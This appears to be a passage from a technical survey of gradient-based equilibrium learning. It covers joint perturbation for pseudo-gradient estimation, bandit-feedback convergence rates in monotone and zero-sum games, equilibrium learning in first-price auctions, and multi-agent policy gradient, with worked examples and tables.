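One estimate of v therefore takes n evaluations of an n-player game, or 2n with centred differences. Each evaluation returns every player's payoff, but the estimate uses only one of those payoffs.

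Martin and Sandholm perturb all the strategies at once. They draw z = (z1, ..., zn), evaluate the game once at x + σz, and use

gi = ui(x + σz)·zi/σ

for every player i. To derive this, we smooth all the payoffs over the whole profile. By the identity above, the derivative of player i's smoothed payoff with respect to player j's strategy is the mean of ui(x + σz)·zj/σ. These derivatives form a matrix, which Martin and Sandholm call the pseudo-Jacobian. The pseudo-gradient needs only the entries where i = j, and those are the means of the gi. With centred differences, two evaluations are enough for any number of players.

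In the running example with a = −3 and b = 3, the pseudo-gradient at the profile (1, 1) is v = (−4, 2). With σ = 0.1 and the draw z = (1, −0.5), the perturbed profile is (1.1, 0.95), where the payoffs are −3.74 and 2.68. The single-point estimates are −3.74 · 1/0.1 = −37.4 and 2.68 · (−0.5)/0.1 = −13.4. Centred differences also use the payoffs at the mirror-image profile (0.9, 1.05), which are −3.24 and 2.28.

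| Estimate from this draw | Player 1 | Player 2 | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, single-point | −37.4 | −13.4 | 1 |
| Joint, centred | −2.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Separate, centred | −4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| True v | −4 | 2 | |

A single draw is unreliable, and here the joint estimates have the wrong sign for player 2. Averaging over many draws reduces the error. Reducing the standard error of player 1's estimate to 1 would take about 1,300 evaluations with joint single-point estimates and 82 with joint centred ones.

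### What joint perturbation does to the noise

With centred differences, player 1's joint estimate in this example is −4z1² − 3z1z2. Separate perturbation gives only the first term. The second term appears because player 2's perturbation also changes player 1's payoff, and the estimate includes that change as if player 1's own move had caused it. This term averages zero because z1 and z2 are independent, but it raises the variance of player 1's estimate from 32 to 41. Player 2's variance rises from 8 to 17 for the same reason.

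Joint perturbation is still the better choice here. It has a total variance of 58 with two evaluations, while separate perturbation has a total variance of 40 with four. If we use four evaluations to average two joint estimates, the total variance falls to 29.

With more players, the saving depends on how strongly they affect each other's payoffs. If each player chooses one number and σ is small, separate centred differences have a variance of 2vi² for player i. Joint perturbation adds to this the squared derivative of ui with respect to each other player's strategy. If these derivatives are all small, joint perturbation is almost n times as efficient for the same number of evaluations. If each is as large as vi, it is only 2n/(n + 1) times as efficient, which is always less than 2.

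Joint perturbation can even do worse near an equilibrium, where vi vanishes but the other players' effects on ui generally don't. At the equilibrium (3, 3) of the Cournot duopoly, separate centred differences give exactly zero, which is the correct value. The joint estimate for firm 1 is −3z1z2, which has a standard deviation of 3 however small σ is. Firms that used it with a fixed step would keep moving randomly around the equilibrium, so they would need to shrink their steps or average many draws.

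### What joint perturbation does to the target

Separate perturbation smooths each player's payoff over that player's own strategy, while joint perturbation smooths it over everyone's strategies. The target under joint perturbation is therefore the pseudo-gradient of a game in which all the players' strategies are randomly perturbed. The two targets are the same in the running example because v is linear. They differ if, say, u1 = −x1²/2 + x1x2². Player 1's slope is then −x1 + x2² with separate smoothing and −x1 + x2² + σ² with joint smoothing, because perturbing x2 raises the average of x2² by σ².

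The extra smoothing can help when payoffs have jumps. Suppose the bidder in the auction example bids 7, and the rival bid of 10 comes from another learner. With σ = 1, the bidder's smoothed slope is about 0.02 if only its own bid is perturbed and 0.18 if both bids are. Perturbing both therefore pushes the bidder more strongly towards a winning bid.

Joint smoothing also preserves strong monotonicity. Its target is the average of v(x + σz) over z, and each shifted copy of v satisfies the inequality with the same μ, so their average does too. This argument doesn't work for separate smoothing because it averages different players' slopes over different profiles.

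### Experiments with up to 20 players

Martin and Sandholm compared joint with separate perturbation in four kinds of game where evaluating the payoffs is expensive:

- In unit-demand auctions, each bidder wants at most one of several different items. Every evaluation solves an assignment problem to find the allocation with the highest total bids.
- In knapsack auctions, bidders compete for limited space and their objects have different sizes. Every evaluation solves an integer programme.
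- In a sequential auction, 10 bidders compete for five identical items sold one after another. Bidders see earlier prices and leave once they win.
- In a continuous version of the card game Goofspiel, 20 players divide a fixed budget among bids for a series of prizes.

They ran the unit-demand and knapsack auctions with both 10 and 20 players. Each strategy was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and σ was 0.1. They averaged over 256 samples in each iteration and repeated each experiment eight times. They let separate perturbation run its evaluations in parallel on the GPU, which makes the comparison harder for their own method.

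To measure exploitability, they trained an approximate best response for each player over 1,024 iterations, then estimated each player's gain from switching to it by averaging over 1,024 plays. This tends to understate exploitability, because the training may miss the best deviation.

Both methods reached about the same exploitability after the same number of iterations. Joint perturbation took much less time per iteration, so it reached any given level sooner, and its lead grew with the number of players. The similar progress per iteration suggests that the extra noise did little harm at this batch size. One likely reason is that the auctions draw new valuations for every sample, so separate perturbation is noisy near equilibrium too. Martin and Sandholm used ordinary gradient play throughout and left optimistic and extragradient updates to future work.

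Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used joint perturbation as a baseline in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*. They tested it on Hexner's game, not football. In Hexner's game, two players race towards a target, and only one of them knows which of two targets is real. In a four-round version, joint perturbation ran for 24 hours and 200 million iterations, while their own method took 17 hours and got much closer to the known equilibrium. They also object that pseudo-gradient methods lack a convergence guarantee for such games.

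This comparison doesn't test the main advantage of joint perturbation, because with two players joint perturbation can at most halve the number of evaluations. Ghimire and colleagues' method also uses the game's equations of motion and a theorem that the informed player needs to mix over at most two actions at a time, neither of which joint perturbation uses. The result still suggests that estimating v with few evaluations isn't enough to make gradient play a good solver for games that require bluffing.

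### Players who see only their own payoffs

In a real market, nobody can test the payoffs at any combination of quantities they like, because all the firms' choices take effect together and each firm sees only its own profit. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

A player in this position can keep a base strategy xi, draw its own zi, play xi + σzi and multiply the resulting payoff by zi/σ. If all players do this in the same round, player i receives ui(x + σz), and its estimate is gi. Players who learn independently from their payoffs therefore already perturb jointly, and did so in papers that predate Martin and Sandholm's. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, write out the smoothed payoff whose gradient such players follow, which averages over all players' perturbations.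 Martin and Sandholm's contribution is to bring joint perturbation to simulations, where perturbing one player at a time was standard.

Unlike a simulator, independent players have to play their perturbed strategies for real. The strategies they play can converge only if σ shrinks to zero, and the single-point estimate becomes noisier as it does. Players must also keep their base strategies far enough from the boundary to leave room for perturbations. (Most of these papers draw zi from the surface of a sphere, which keeps each perturbation to a known size, and multiply the estimate by the number of coordinates.)

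Two-point estimates would reduce the noise, but a player who compares two rounds can't be sure the other players kept the same strategies. Suppose both players in the running example move by +0.1 from (1, 1) in the same round. Player 1's payoff falls by 0.735, so it infers a slope of −7.35 when the true slope is −4. Player 2 infers 5.25 when the true slope is 2. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, conclude that multi-point methods would require a lot of communication between players, and use single-point estimates instead.

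However, this error averages out if the players draw their perturbations independently. Two-point estimates can then work as long as the base strategies barely change between the two rounds. The players still need a common timetable, but they do not need to share any information about their payoffs or perturbations.

### Rates in monotone games

Bravo and colleagues prove that play converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 in games that satisfy Rosen's condition, if the steps and perturbations shrink at suitable rates. The players use rules from a family that includes projected gradient play, and they do not need to know that they are in a game. If the game is strongly monotone, the expected squared distance to equilibrium after n rounds is at most of order n^(−1/3).

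This rate comes from choosing σ to balance noise against bias. With steps of order 1/n, the noise contributes a term of order 1/(nσ²) to the squared distance, and the proof bounds the bias's contribution by a term of order σ. The two terms are of the same order when σ is of order n^(−1/3).

A better rate is possible in a strongly monotone game because the pull towards equilibrium grows with distance. A bias of order σ can therefore hold the players only about σ away, a squared distance of order σ². With perturbations of order n^(−1/4), bias and noise each contribute order n^(−1/2) to the squared distance. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) achieves this rate by fitting the perturbations to the strategy set, so that players near a boundary explore mostly along it. No rule can improve on this rate in general, because it is the best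 possible even for a single player with noisy payoffs. When players have noisy gradients, the corresponding rate is 1/n.

If players share a constraint, such as the capacity of a network, they must also learn its Lagrange multiplier, which determines how strongly the constraint affects their choices. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2024) adds a fictitious player who chooses this multiplier. The enlarged game is monotone but not strongly monotone, even if the original game is strongly monotone, so the paper adds a small, shrinking penalty on the multiplier. It proves a convergence rate of t^(−4/7) for linear constraints. Each player must observe its own payoff and how far the group is from the constraint's limit. The players converge to the normalised equilibrium in which they all have the same weight.

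When the game is monotone but not strongly monotone, Dong and colleagues prove a rate of T^(−1/4). The bound is on a measure of distance built from a function no more curved than the players' payoffs, so where payoffs are nearly flat, the measure can be small even if the players are far from equilibrium. The rate is T^(−1/6) if payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that in matrix games the T^(−1/4) bound generally implies only T^(−1/8) for exploitability.

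### Why zero-sum players learn slowly from payoffs

In a matrix game, each player has finitely many actions, and its strategy is a set of probabilities over them. With bandit feedback, each player draws an action and sees only its payoff from the actions drawn. For zero-sum matrix games with this feedback, researchers had proved last-iterate rates of T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) improved the high-probability rate to T^(−1/5). The average strategies converge at T^(−1/2), so a natural question was whether the last iterate could match that rate.

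Fiegel and colleagues prove that it can't if players don't see each other's actions. In their example, player 1 either loses 1 or loses nothing, with these probabilities of losing:

| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Player 1's second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

At equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), so it has to learn ε. Player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2 whatever ε is, but then both of player 1's actions lose exactly half the time, and player 1 can learn nothing about ε. If player 2 instead chooses its first action with probability 1/2 + δ, then ε changes player 1's chance of losing by 2δε. Detecting a change this small takes about 1/(δε)² rounds.

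So player 2's mistakes allow player 1 to learn. If δ could stay large, player 1 would learn ε to within about T^(−1/2) after T rounds. If every error has to shrink like T^(−r), both δ and ε are of that size. Detecting ε then requires T · T^(−4r) to be at least of order 1, so r can't exceed 1/4. If only the expected error matters, players can do better by making large deviations in a small fraction of rounds. If that fraction is T^(−r), T · T^(−3r) must be at least of order 1, so r can be as large as 1/3.

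Fiegel and colleagues show that both rates are achievable, up to logarithmic factors. In one of their algorithms, the players draw a shared random number at the start and use it to schedule rounds in which both explore. In the other rounds, both play their best current estimates. A second algorithm achieves T^(−1/4) without shared randomness, but the players need to know T in advance. It modifies the payoffs, much like the perturbation methods in the section on cycling.

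The lower bound depends on players not seeing each other's actions. A player who saw them could estimate each entry of the payoff matrix separately. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (2026) explains why it is still difficult to use this information to get a t^(−1/2) last-iterate rate. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) cites a 2026 result that achieves a rate of about d²/√t with high probability, where d reflects the number of actions. Seeing the opponent's actions therefore removes most of the slowdown caused by requiring the last iterate to converge.

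*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-sum games with continuous strategies. The players choose points x and y from convex sets and see the exact payoff ⟨x, Ay⟩, but don't know the matrix A. The paper proves that the last iterate converges at a rate of Õ(T^(−1/4)) with high probability. Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply because the players see exact payoffs rather than the outcome of a random draw, so a faster rate may be possible.

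Their algorithm uses two-point estimation on a common timetable. Players keep their base strategies fixed for a phase. They play the base strategy in about half of its rounds, and in the rest they move a small fraction λ of the way towards a randomly chosen exploratory strategy. Comparing payoffs between the two kinds of round shows how they respond to the exploratory strategy. The opponent's exploration adds noise of order λ, which stays bounded when the payoff difference is divided by λ. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds and leaves an error of order 1/t. After k rounds the players have completed about k^(1/4) phases, which gives the rate.

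The table compares how many times more rounds it takes to halve each bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Game and feedback | Quantity bounded | Rate | Rounds to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone, noisy gradients | Expected squared distance | 1/T | 2 times |
| Strongly monotone, payoffs only | Expected squared distance | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Zero-sum matrix, average strategies | Exploitability | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
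| Zero-sum matrix, last iterate | Expected exploitability | T^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Zero-sum matrix, last iterate | Exploitability, with high probability | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |

### Extremum seeking

Control engineers solve the same problem with oscillations instead of random draws. In extremum seeking, each player makes its strategy oscillate and uses the response of its payoff to find the uphill direction. In the version that Rodrigues and colleagues study, player i follows

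dxi/dt = √(αiωi)·cos(ωit − ki·ui(x)),

where ωi is its frequency and αi and ki are positive constants. The player needs only its current payoff, which shifts the phase of the oscillation. If its payoff rises with xi, the phase advances more slowly while xi is increasing and faster while xi is decreasing. The player therefore spends more time moving up than down and drifts uphill. Averaged over the fast oscillations, its strategy follows

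dxi/dt = (αiki/2)·vi(x),

which is gradient play at a speed that the player chooses. The cosine also limits the rate of change to √(αiωi), however large or erratic the payoffs are. This is useful for machines that can't move faster than a certain speed.

Each player must use a different frequency, for the same reason that random perturbations must be independent. If two players oscillated together, each would mistake the effect of the other's movement for the effect of its own, as the players who both tried +0.1 did. Players can draw independent random perturbations without coordinating, but if they choose their own frequencies, two of them could pick the same one by accident.

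For quadratic games, Rodrigues and colleagues prove that players who start close enough to the equilibrium approach it exponentially fast and then stay in a small neighbourhood. The result requires each player's own curvature to exceed the sum of the others' effects on its slope. In the running example, this means |a| and |b| must be below 1, which excludes a = −3 and b = 3, although the averaged equation also converges for those values.

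Higher frequencies shrink the neighbourhood but make the players move faster. Rodrigues and colleagues give the neighbourhood's size as order 1/ω, where ω is a common scale for the frequencies. This estimate seems too small, because even at the equilibrium each strategy oscillates with amplitude √(αi/ωi), which is of order 1/√ω. Quadrupling all the frequencies would halve the oscillations and double the maximum speeds.

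## Auctions: convergence where the known conditions fail

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit bids without seeing anyone else's, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to itself but knows only the distribution of the others' values. A strategy is therefore a bid function β, which gives a bid β(x) for every value x the bidder might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no bidder can raise its expected payoff by changing its own bid function.

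Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b up to 1/2 wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value x expects a payoff of (x − b)·2b. This is highest at b = x/2, so both bidding half their value is an equilibrium. In a second-price auction, everyone bidding their full value is an equilibrium.

### Why the slope of a single auction misleads

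In a single first-price auction, the slope of a bidder's payoff is 0 if it is losing and −1 if it is winning, because a slightly higher bid usually changes only the price. The slope of the expected payoff against a rival who bids half its value is

2(x − b) − 2b.

The second term is the average of the single-auction slopes, since the bidder wins with probability 2b. The first term is the gain from winning more often, which comes entirely from the rare auctions where a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win. Averaging the single-auction slopes leaves this gain out, however many auctions are included. A bidder who follows these slopes always lowers its bid. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, trained neural networks on them, and all the bidders ended up bidding zero at every value.

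Payoffs reflect wins and losses, so a bidder recovers both terms by comparing average payoffs at different bids. This is why the smoothing estimators from the previous section work here.

### Neural pseudogradient ascent

Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, represent each bid function as a small neural network that takes a value and returns a bid. The players' strategies are then the weights of their networks. Each iteration of their method, neural pseudogradient ascent, has five steps:

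1. Draw a large batch of values for all bidders (about 131,000 sets) and compute each bidder's average payoff with the current networks.
2. For each bidder, make 64 copies of its network and add normal noise to the weights of each copy.
3. Play each copy against the other bidders' current networks, and record how much its average payoff differs from the current one.
4. Average the 64 forward-difference estimates of the bidder's smoothed gradient.
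5. Update all the networks along their estimated gradients.

In most experiments, the networks start close to bidding their full value. A bidder that never wins would get a payoff of zero from every copy and so learn nothing.

Where a formula for the equilibrium exists, error has two natural measures: the share of equilibrium payoff a bidder loses by using the learned bid function against equilibrium opponents, and the root-mean-square difference between learned and equilibrium bids. The table lists payoff losses from Bichler and colleagues and bid errors from Heidekrüger and colleagues, all for first-price auctions.

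| Distribution of values | Bidders | Payoff lost | Bid error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.007 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.84% | 0.030 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.37 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 3.1% | 1.88 |

Payoffs change little near the best bid, so a bidder can miss it and still earn almost the highest payoff. In the example with two uniform bidders, bidding 0.05 too little lowers the payoff by only 0.005. The method also maximises the average payoff over all values, so it can bid badly at values that are rare or seldom win. With ten bidders and normal values, Heidekrüger and colleagues estimated that a bidder could gain only 0.012 on average by changing its bids, but 2.17 at the worst value sampled.

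The method also works when bidders want different combinations of items. Bichler and colleagues tested auctions where two local bidders each want one item and a global bidder wants both. Local bidders' values ranged from 0 to 1, and bid errors were at most about 0.02 under the four payment rules with known equilibria. Heidekrüger and colleagues studied a first-price auction with six bidders and six items, which has no known equilibrium formula. They found strategies in 81 minutes on one graphics card and estimated that no bidder could gain more than 1% of its payoff by deviating.

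Symmetric bidders can share one network. *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023) extends the method to bidders with different value distributions, who need separate networks. According to Martin and Sandholm, the method came close to the equilibrium in every model where a formula for the equilibrium exists.

### Learning over discretised bids

*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) restricts values and bids to a grid, so it needs no neural networks. For each value on the grid, a bidder learns a probability for each possible bid. The bidder's expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, so the slope with respect to each one is well defined and the method needs no smoothing. The paper's main algorithm uses dual averaging, which belongs to the follow-the-regularised-leader family discussed in the section on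 cycling.

Linear payoffs also make the result easier to check. If the algorithm converges to a pure strategy, that strategy is an equilibrium of the discretised game. For single-item auctions, such an equilibrium provably approximates an equilibrium of the continuous game, if one exists. The algorithm finds equilibria of standard symmetric auctions in seconds, but the grid grows very quickly with the number of items a bidder can bid on.

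### The known conditions fail

We can write down the pseudo-gradient for two bidders with uniform values who use the same increasing bid function β. If a bidder with value x raises its bid by a small amount h, it overtakes rivals whose values are up to h/β′(x) above its own, and each of these wins earns it x − β(x). In a first-price auction it also pays h more whenever it would have won anyway, which has probability x. So the slopes are

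first-price: (x − β(x))/β′(x) − x

second-price: (x − β(x))/β′(x).

The Minty condition requires that the slope times the bid's distance above equilibrium, averaged over all values, is never positive. In the second-price auction the equilibrium bid is x, so this average is the integral of −(x − β(x))²/β′(x), and the condition holds for increasing β. If learning follows these slopes in continuous time, the mean squared distance to equilibrium falls as long as β stays increasing.

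Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, prove that the first-price auction fails the condition. Suppose both bidders bid 0.8x for values x up to 1/2, and 0.4 + 0.2(x − 1/2) above that. A bidder with value 0.75 bids 0.45, above the equilibrium bid of 0.375. The slope of its expected payoff with respect to its bid is 0.3/0.2 − 0.75 = 0.75, so gradient learning raises the bid further. The slope is positive because the bid function is nearly flat here, so a small raise beats the rival over a much wider range of values. The average of this slope times the bid's deviation from equilibrium is positive, since values below 1/2 contribute −3/320 and values above it contribute 6/320. The condition also fails arbitrarily close to equilibrium, which rules out even local variational stability.

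Neither auction is monotone, and Bichler and colleagues also rule out two weaker conditions. Pseudo-monotonicity requires that if moving from one profile towards a second brings no first-order gain, then continuing in the same direction from the second brings none either. Quasi-monotonicity requires this only when the first move brings a strict loss. Their counterexamples are bid functions with a nearly flat stretch in the middle.

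Yet learning converges in their experiments. They plotted the gradient paths for bid functions made of two straight pieces, one for values below 1/2 and one for values above. Some paths move away from the first-price equilibrium for a while, but all end there.

### What uniqueness guarantees

Setting the first-price slope to zero gives xβ′ + β = x. The left-hand side is the derivative of xβ, so xβ = x²/2 plus a constant. The constant is zero because a bidder with value 0 bids 0, so β = x/2. Bichler and colleagues extend this result to any number of bidders and a broad family of value distributions. They prove that, among bid functions whose slope stays above some positive number, symmetric gradient learning can stop only at the equilibrium.

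So if learning converges within this class, it converges to the equilibrium, but the result doesn't rule out cycling or divergence. It also doesn't cover the case where part of the bid function becomes flat, because the formula for the slope then divides by zero. The result applies only to bidders who share a bid function.

### Are symmetric auctions potential games?

The 2021 paper on neural pseudogradient ascent offered a different explanation. If all bidders share one network, there is only one payoff function, which is what each bidder earns when everyone uses the same bid function. The paper argued that this function is a potential for the game, so gradient play must converge to a local equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm repeat the argument.

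The payoff that bidders share when they use the same strategy isn't a potential for the learning rule. Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each bids k times its value. Each then expects to earn (1 − k)/3, which is highest at k = 0, so maximizing this shared payoff would lead both to bid nothing. The algorithm perturbs one bidder's network while holding the other's fixed, so it follows the slope (1 − 2k)/(3k), which is zero at the equilibrium, k = 1/2. From any k below 1/2, learning raises k and therefore lowers the shared payoff. Bichler and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to their 2024 paper that payoffs don't always rise along gradient paths, even in the symmetric case.

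In general, no other function can serve as a potential. Suppose the bidders share the bid function px + qx² and learn p and q. At the equilibrium, p = 1/2 and q = 0, the matrix of derivatives of the shared update has rows (−4/3, −3/2) and (−1, −6/5). This matrix isn't symmetric, so the update isn't the gradient of any function of p and q, and a potential can't explain convergence. The equilibrium still attracts nearby play because both eigenvalues are negative.

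Heidekrüger and colleagues proposed another condition as sufficient for convergence and reported that numerical checks were consistent with it in all their auctions. But the condition compares a bidder's slopes at two of its own bids while the opponents' strategies stay fixed, so it amounts to strict concavity in each player's own bid. That doesn't guarantee convergence, as the strong attraction game shows.

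### A proof for bidders who share a strategy

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove convergence in symmetric first-price auctions by measuring distance differently. Let y(x) = β(x) − x/2 be the error at value x in the example with two uniform bidders. When each value's bid follows its own slope, the error changes at the rate

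−y/β′ − x·y′/β′.

The first term shrinks the error, and the second carries errors from lower values to higher ones. At a smooth peak of y, y′ is zero and only the first term remains, so the largest error falls even when the mean squared error rises. In the counterexample to the Minty condition, errors at high values grow because the peak error of 0.15 at x = 1/2 spreads to higher x, but none exceeds that peak.

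A rigorous proof has to handle kinks that can develop in a smooth bid function and flat stretches in the starting function. The theorem covers every continuous starting bid function that never falls as the value rises and keeps bids between zero and the bidder's value. For example, if both bidders start by bidding zero, a bidder with value x later bids kx, where dk/dt = (1 − 2k)/k. The fraction k reaches 0.49 by about t = 0.73. So bidders who follow the slope of their expected payoff can move away from zero bids, where learning from single-auction slopes gets stuck.

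With two bidders, the largest error shrinks exponentially, but with n ≥ 3 bidders the bound on it is of order t^(−1/(n−2)), and no better exponent is possible. For ten bidders this is t^(−1/8), so t must grow by a factor of 256 to halve the bound. Bidders with low values almost never win against many rivals, so their payoffs hardly depend on their bids. This is consistent with the large bid errors in the experiment with ten bidders and normal values.

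The theorem also covers some forms of price competition and pay-as-bid auctions for several units where each bidder wants one. It doesn't cover risk-averse bidders, contests where losers also pay, or neural networks, where changing one weight changes the bids at many values. In experiments by Heidekrüger and colleagues, neural pseudogradient ascent converged for risk-averse bidders, so the theory still explains only some of the observed convergence.

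Learning can converge without reaching an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues construct a family of two-player pricing games with a parameter θ that affects payoffs but not the learning dynamics, so the players learn the same prices whatever θ is. When θ is above 27/16, though, a player with the lowest possible cost could gain by raising its price from 1/2 to 2/3, an improvement it never finds by following the local slope. This can't happen in a standard first-price auction, where the limit is always an equilibrium.

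### Bidders who learn separately

Competing firms don't share a bid function, and small differences in their starting points or their noise make their strategies diverge. The main question the 2026 proof leaves open is whether they converge again. In one simple and encouraging case, two bidders with uniform values bid k1x and k2x when their value is x, and each learns its own fraction. Differentiating their expected payoffs near the equilibrium shows that the gap between k1 and k2 shrinks at a rate of 10/3, while the smaller fraction approaches 1/2 at a rate of 4/3. But each bidder here learns only one number, and the difficulties with flat stretches arise only for more flexible bid functions.

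Most of the available theory for separate learners on a grid of bids concerns averages over time. The average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions of play in which no bidder would gain by committing in advance to a fixed bid for any of its values. In first-price auctions this set can stay large however fine the grid is, so convergence to it doesn't explain why bidders end up near the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

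*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) reduces the set by using a further property of projected gradient ascent. On average, learners who use it also have no regret about certain small shifts of probability between bids, those that follow the gradient of a quadratic function. Adding these conditions gives a smaller set, which a linear programme can compute. In many of the auctions the paper examines, this set shrinks towards the continuous game's equilibrium as the grid becomes finer, even where the original set doesn't. Because of the grid, the discretised auction may have no pure symmetric equilibrium, and learners may then have to mix between neighbouring bids. There is still no full convergence theory.

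A more complete result holds when values are fixed and known. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, consider bidders with whole-number values v1 ≥ v2 ≥ ..., who learn probabilities over whole-number bids below their values. If the top two use projected gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, the seller's long-run average revenue is at least v2 − 2, whatever the others do. The winner's value is on average at least v1 − 2. If v1 exceeds v2 by more than 2, the averages converge to v2 and v1, as in a second-price auction with truthful bids. Earlier proofs for gradient ascent needed at least three bidders tied for the highest value. The new theorem doesn't establish whether the bids themselves settle down, so they could still fluctuate from one auction to the next.

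## Comparison with other gradient-based learning by multiple agents

The bidders in the auction experiments learned the weights of a neural network, and many other methods for training several agents together work the same way. Mazumdar and colleagues show that generative adversarial networks, multi-agent policy gradient and some forms of Q-learning fit the framework of gradient play. Other rules differ from gradient play because each agent predicts how its opponents will learn.

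### Gradient play on policy parameters

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent learns the policy's parameters. To estimate its gradient, it multiplies its payoff by the derivative of the log-probability of the action it took. If the action is a number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean the agent learns, this is the single-point estimate from the section on learning from payoffs.

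Payoffs usually stop being concave when players learn parameters that determine their strategies, rather than the strategies themselves. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so the slope of its payoff in its probability p of cooperating is always −1. If it learns p directly, starting at 1/2, it reaches certain defection after half a unit of time. If it instead learns θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), its payoff is neither concave nor convex in θ. The slope in θ is −p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does, and p takes about 108 units of time to fall from 1/2 to 0.01.

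Each agent's data also depend on the other agents' policies. Those policies change as the others learn, so an agent's old data can mislead it even if they were recorded accurately.

### Two players with two actions each

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed gradient play on action probabilities in the smallest interesting case. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities with which the players choose their first actions. Each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probability, so the slopes have the form

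v1 = k1·p2 − c1

v2 = k2·p1 − c2,

where the constants come from the payoff table. Singh and colleagues call the continuous-time version, with projection onto the square of allowed probabilities, infinitesimal gradient ascent.

J has a zero diagonal and eigenvalues ±√(k1k2). If k1k2 is positive, almost every path ends at an equilibrium on the boundary. If k1k2 is zero, as in the prisoner's dilemma, play also ends on the boundary. If k1k2 is negative, the players move along ellipses around the point where both slopes vanish. When that point is inside the square, it is a mixed equilibrium, and players who don't start there circle it forever.

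Singh and colleagues prove that the players' average payoffs nevertheless converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. Over one lap of an ellipse, p1 and p2 average to the coordinates of its centre. Their deviations from the centre are a cosine and a sine, whose product averages zero. Payoffs contain only p1, p2 and their product, so the average payoff over a lap equals the payoff at the centre.

In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, players who start at a corner move along an edge and then follow a circle of radius 1/2 around the equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff varies between −1/2 and 1/2 and averages zero, its equilibrium value. With a fixed step size, the players would spiral outwards, as in the bilinear game. Singh and colleagues extend their theorem to shrinking steps, such as k^(−2/3) in round k, but only sketch the proof.

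The theorem is about reaching equilibrium payoffs, which can be poor. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players end up with −2 when they could have had −1.

### Policy gradient in Markov games

Most multi-agent reinforcement learning takes place in Markov games, where players act repeatedly in a shared state. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defines these as games in which the current state and all players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Each player tries to maximise its total payoff, with later payoffs discounted. In independent policy gradient, each player follows the gradient of its own discounted total with respect to its own policy.

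The total payoff isn't concave even in simple cases. Suppose a player earns 1 only if it chooses "right" in two successive states, which it does with probabilities p and q. Its expected payoff is pq. At p = q = 0 both slopes are zero, so the player gets stuck without ever visiting the second state, although p = q = 1 would be better. If play sometimes starts in the second state, the slope in q becomes positive and the player escapes.

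This works in general when the player observes the state. With the other players' policies fixed, the slope towards an action in a given state equals the discounted frequency of visits to that state times the action's advantage over the current policy. If a policy isn't optimal, some action has a positive advantage in some state. So if players visit every state whatever their policies, every first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

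In a Markov potential game, a single function tracks how each player's total payoff changes when that player changes its policy. With exact gradients and small enough steps, independent policy gradient raises this function and approaches the set of Nash equilibria. Larger policy changes can fail, as simultaneous best response did in the effort game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) explains that simultaneous policy iteration can cycle, but that a smoothed version, in which each player moves only part of the way to its improved policy, converges to an approximate equilibrium.

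In zero-sum Markov games the players have no common function to increase, so the known convergence proofs are for methods that change the update or the payoffs. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) gives the first convergence guarantees for policy gradient in a broader class of two-player games, where payoffs can also depend on how often a player takes each action in each state. One of its two methods is nested, and in the other the players take turns updating their policies. Both tolerate errors in the gradients, so the players don't have to share their policies.

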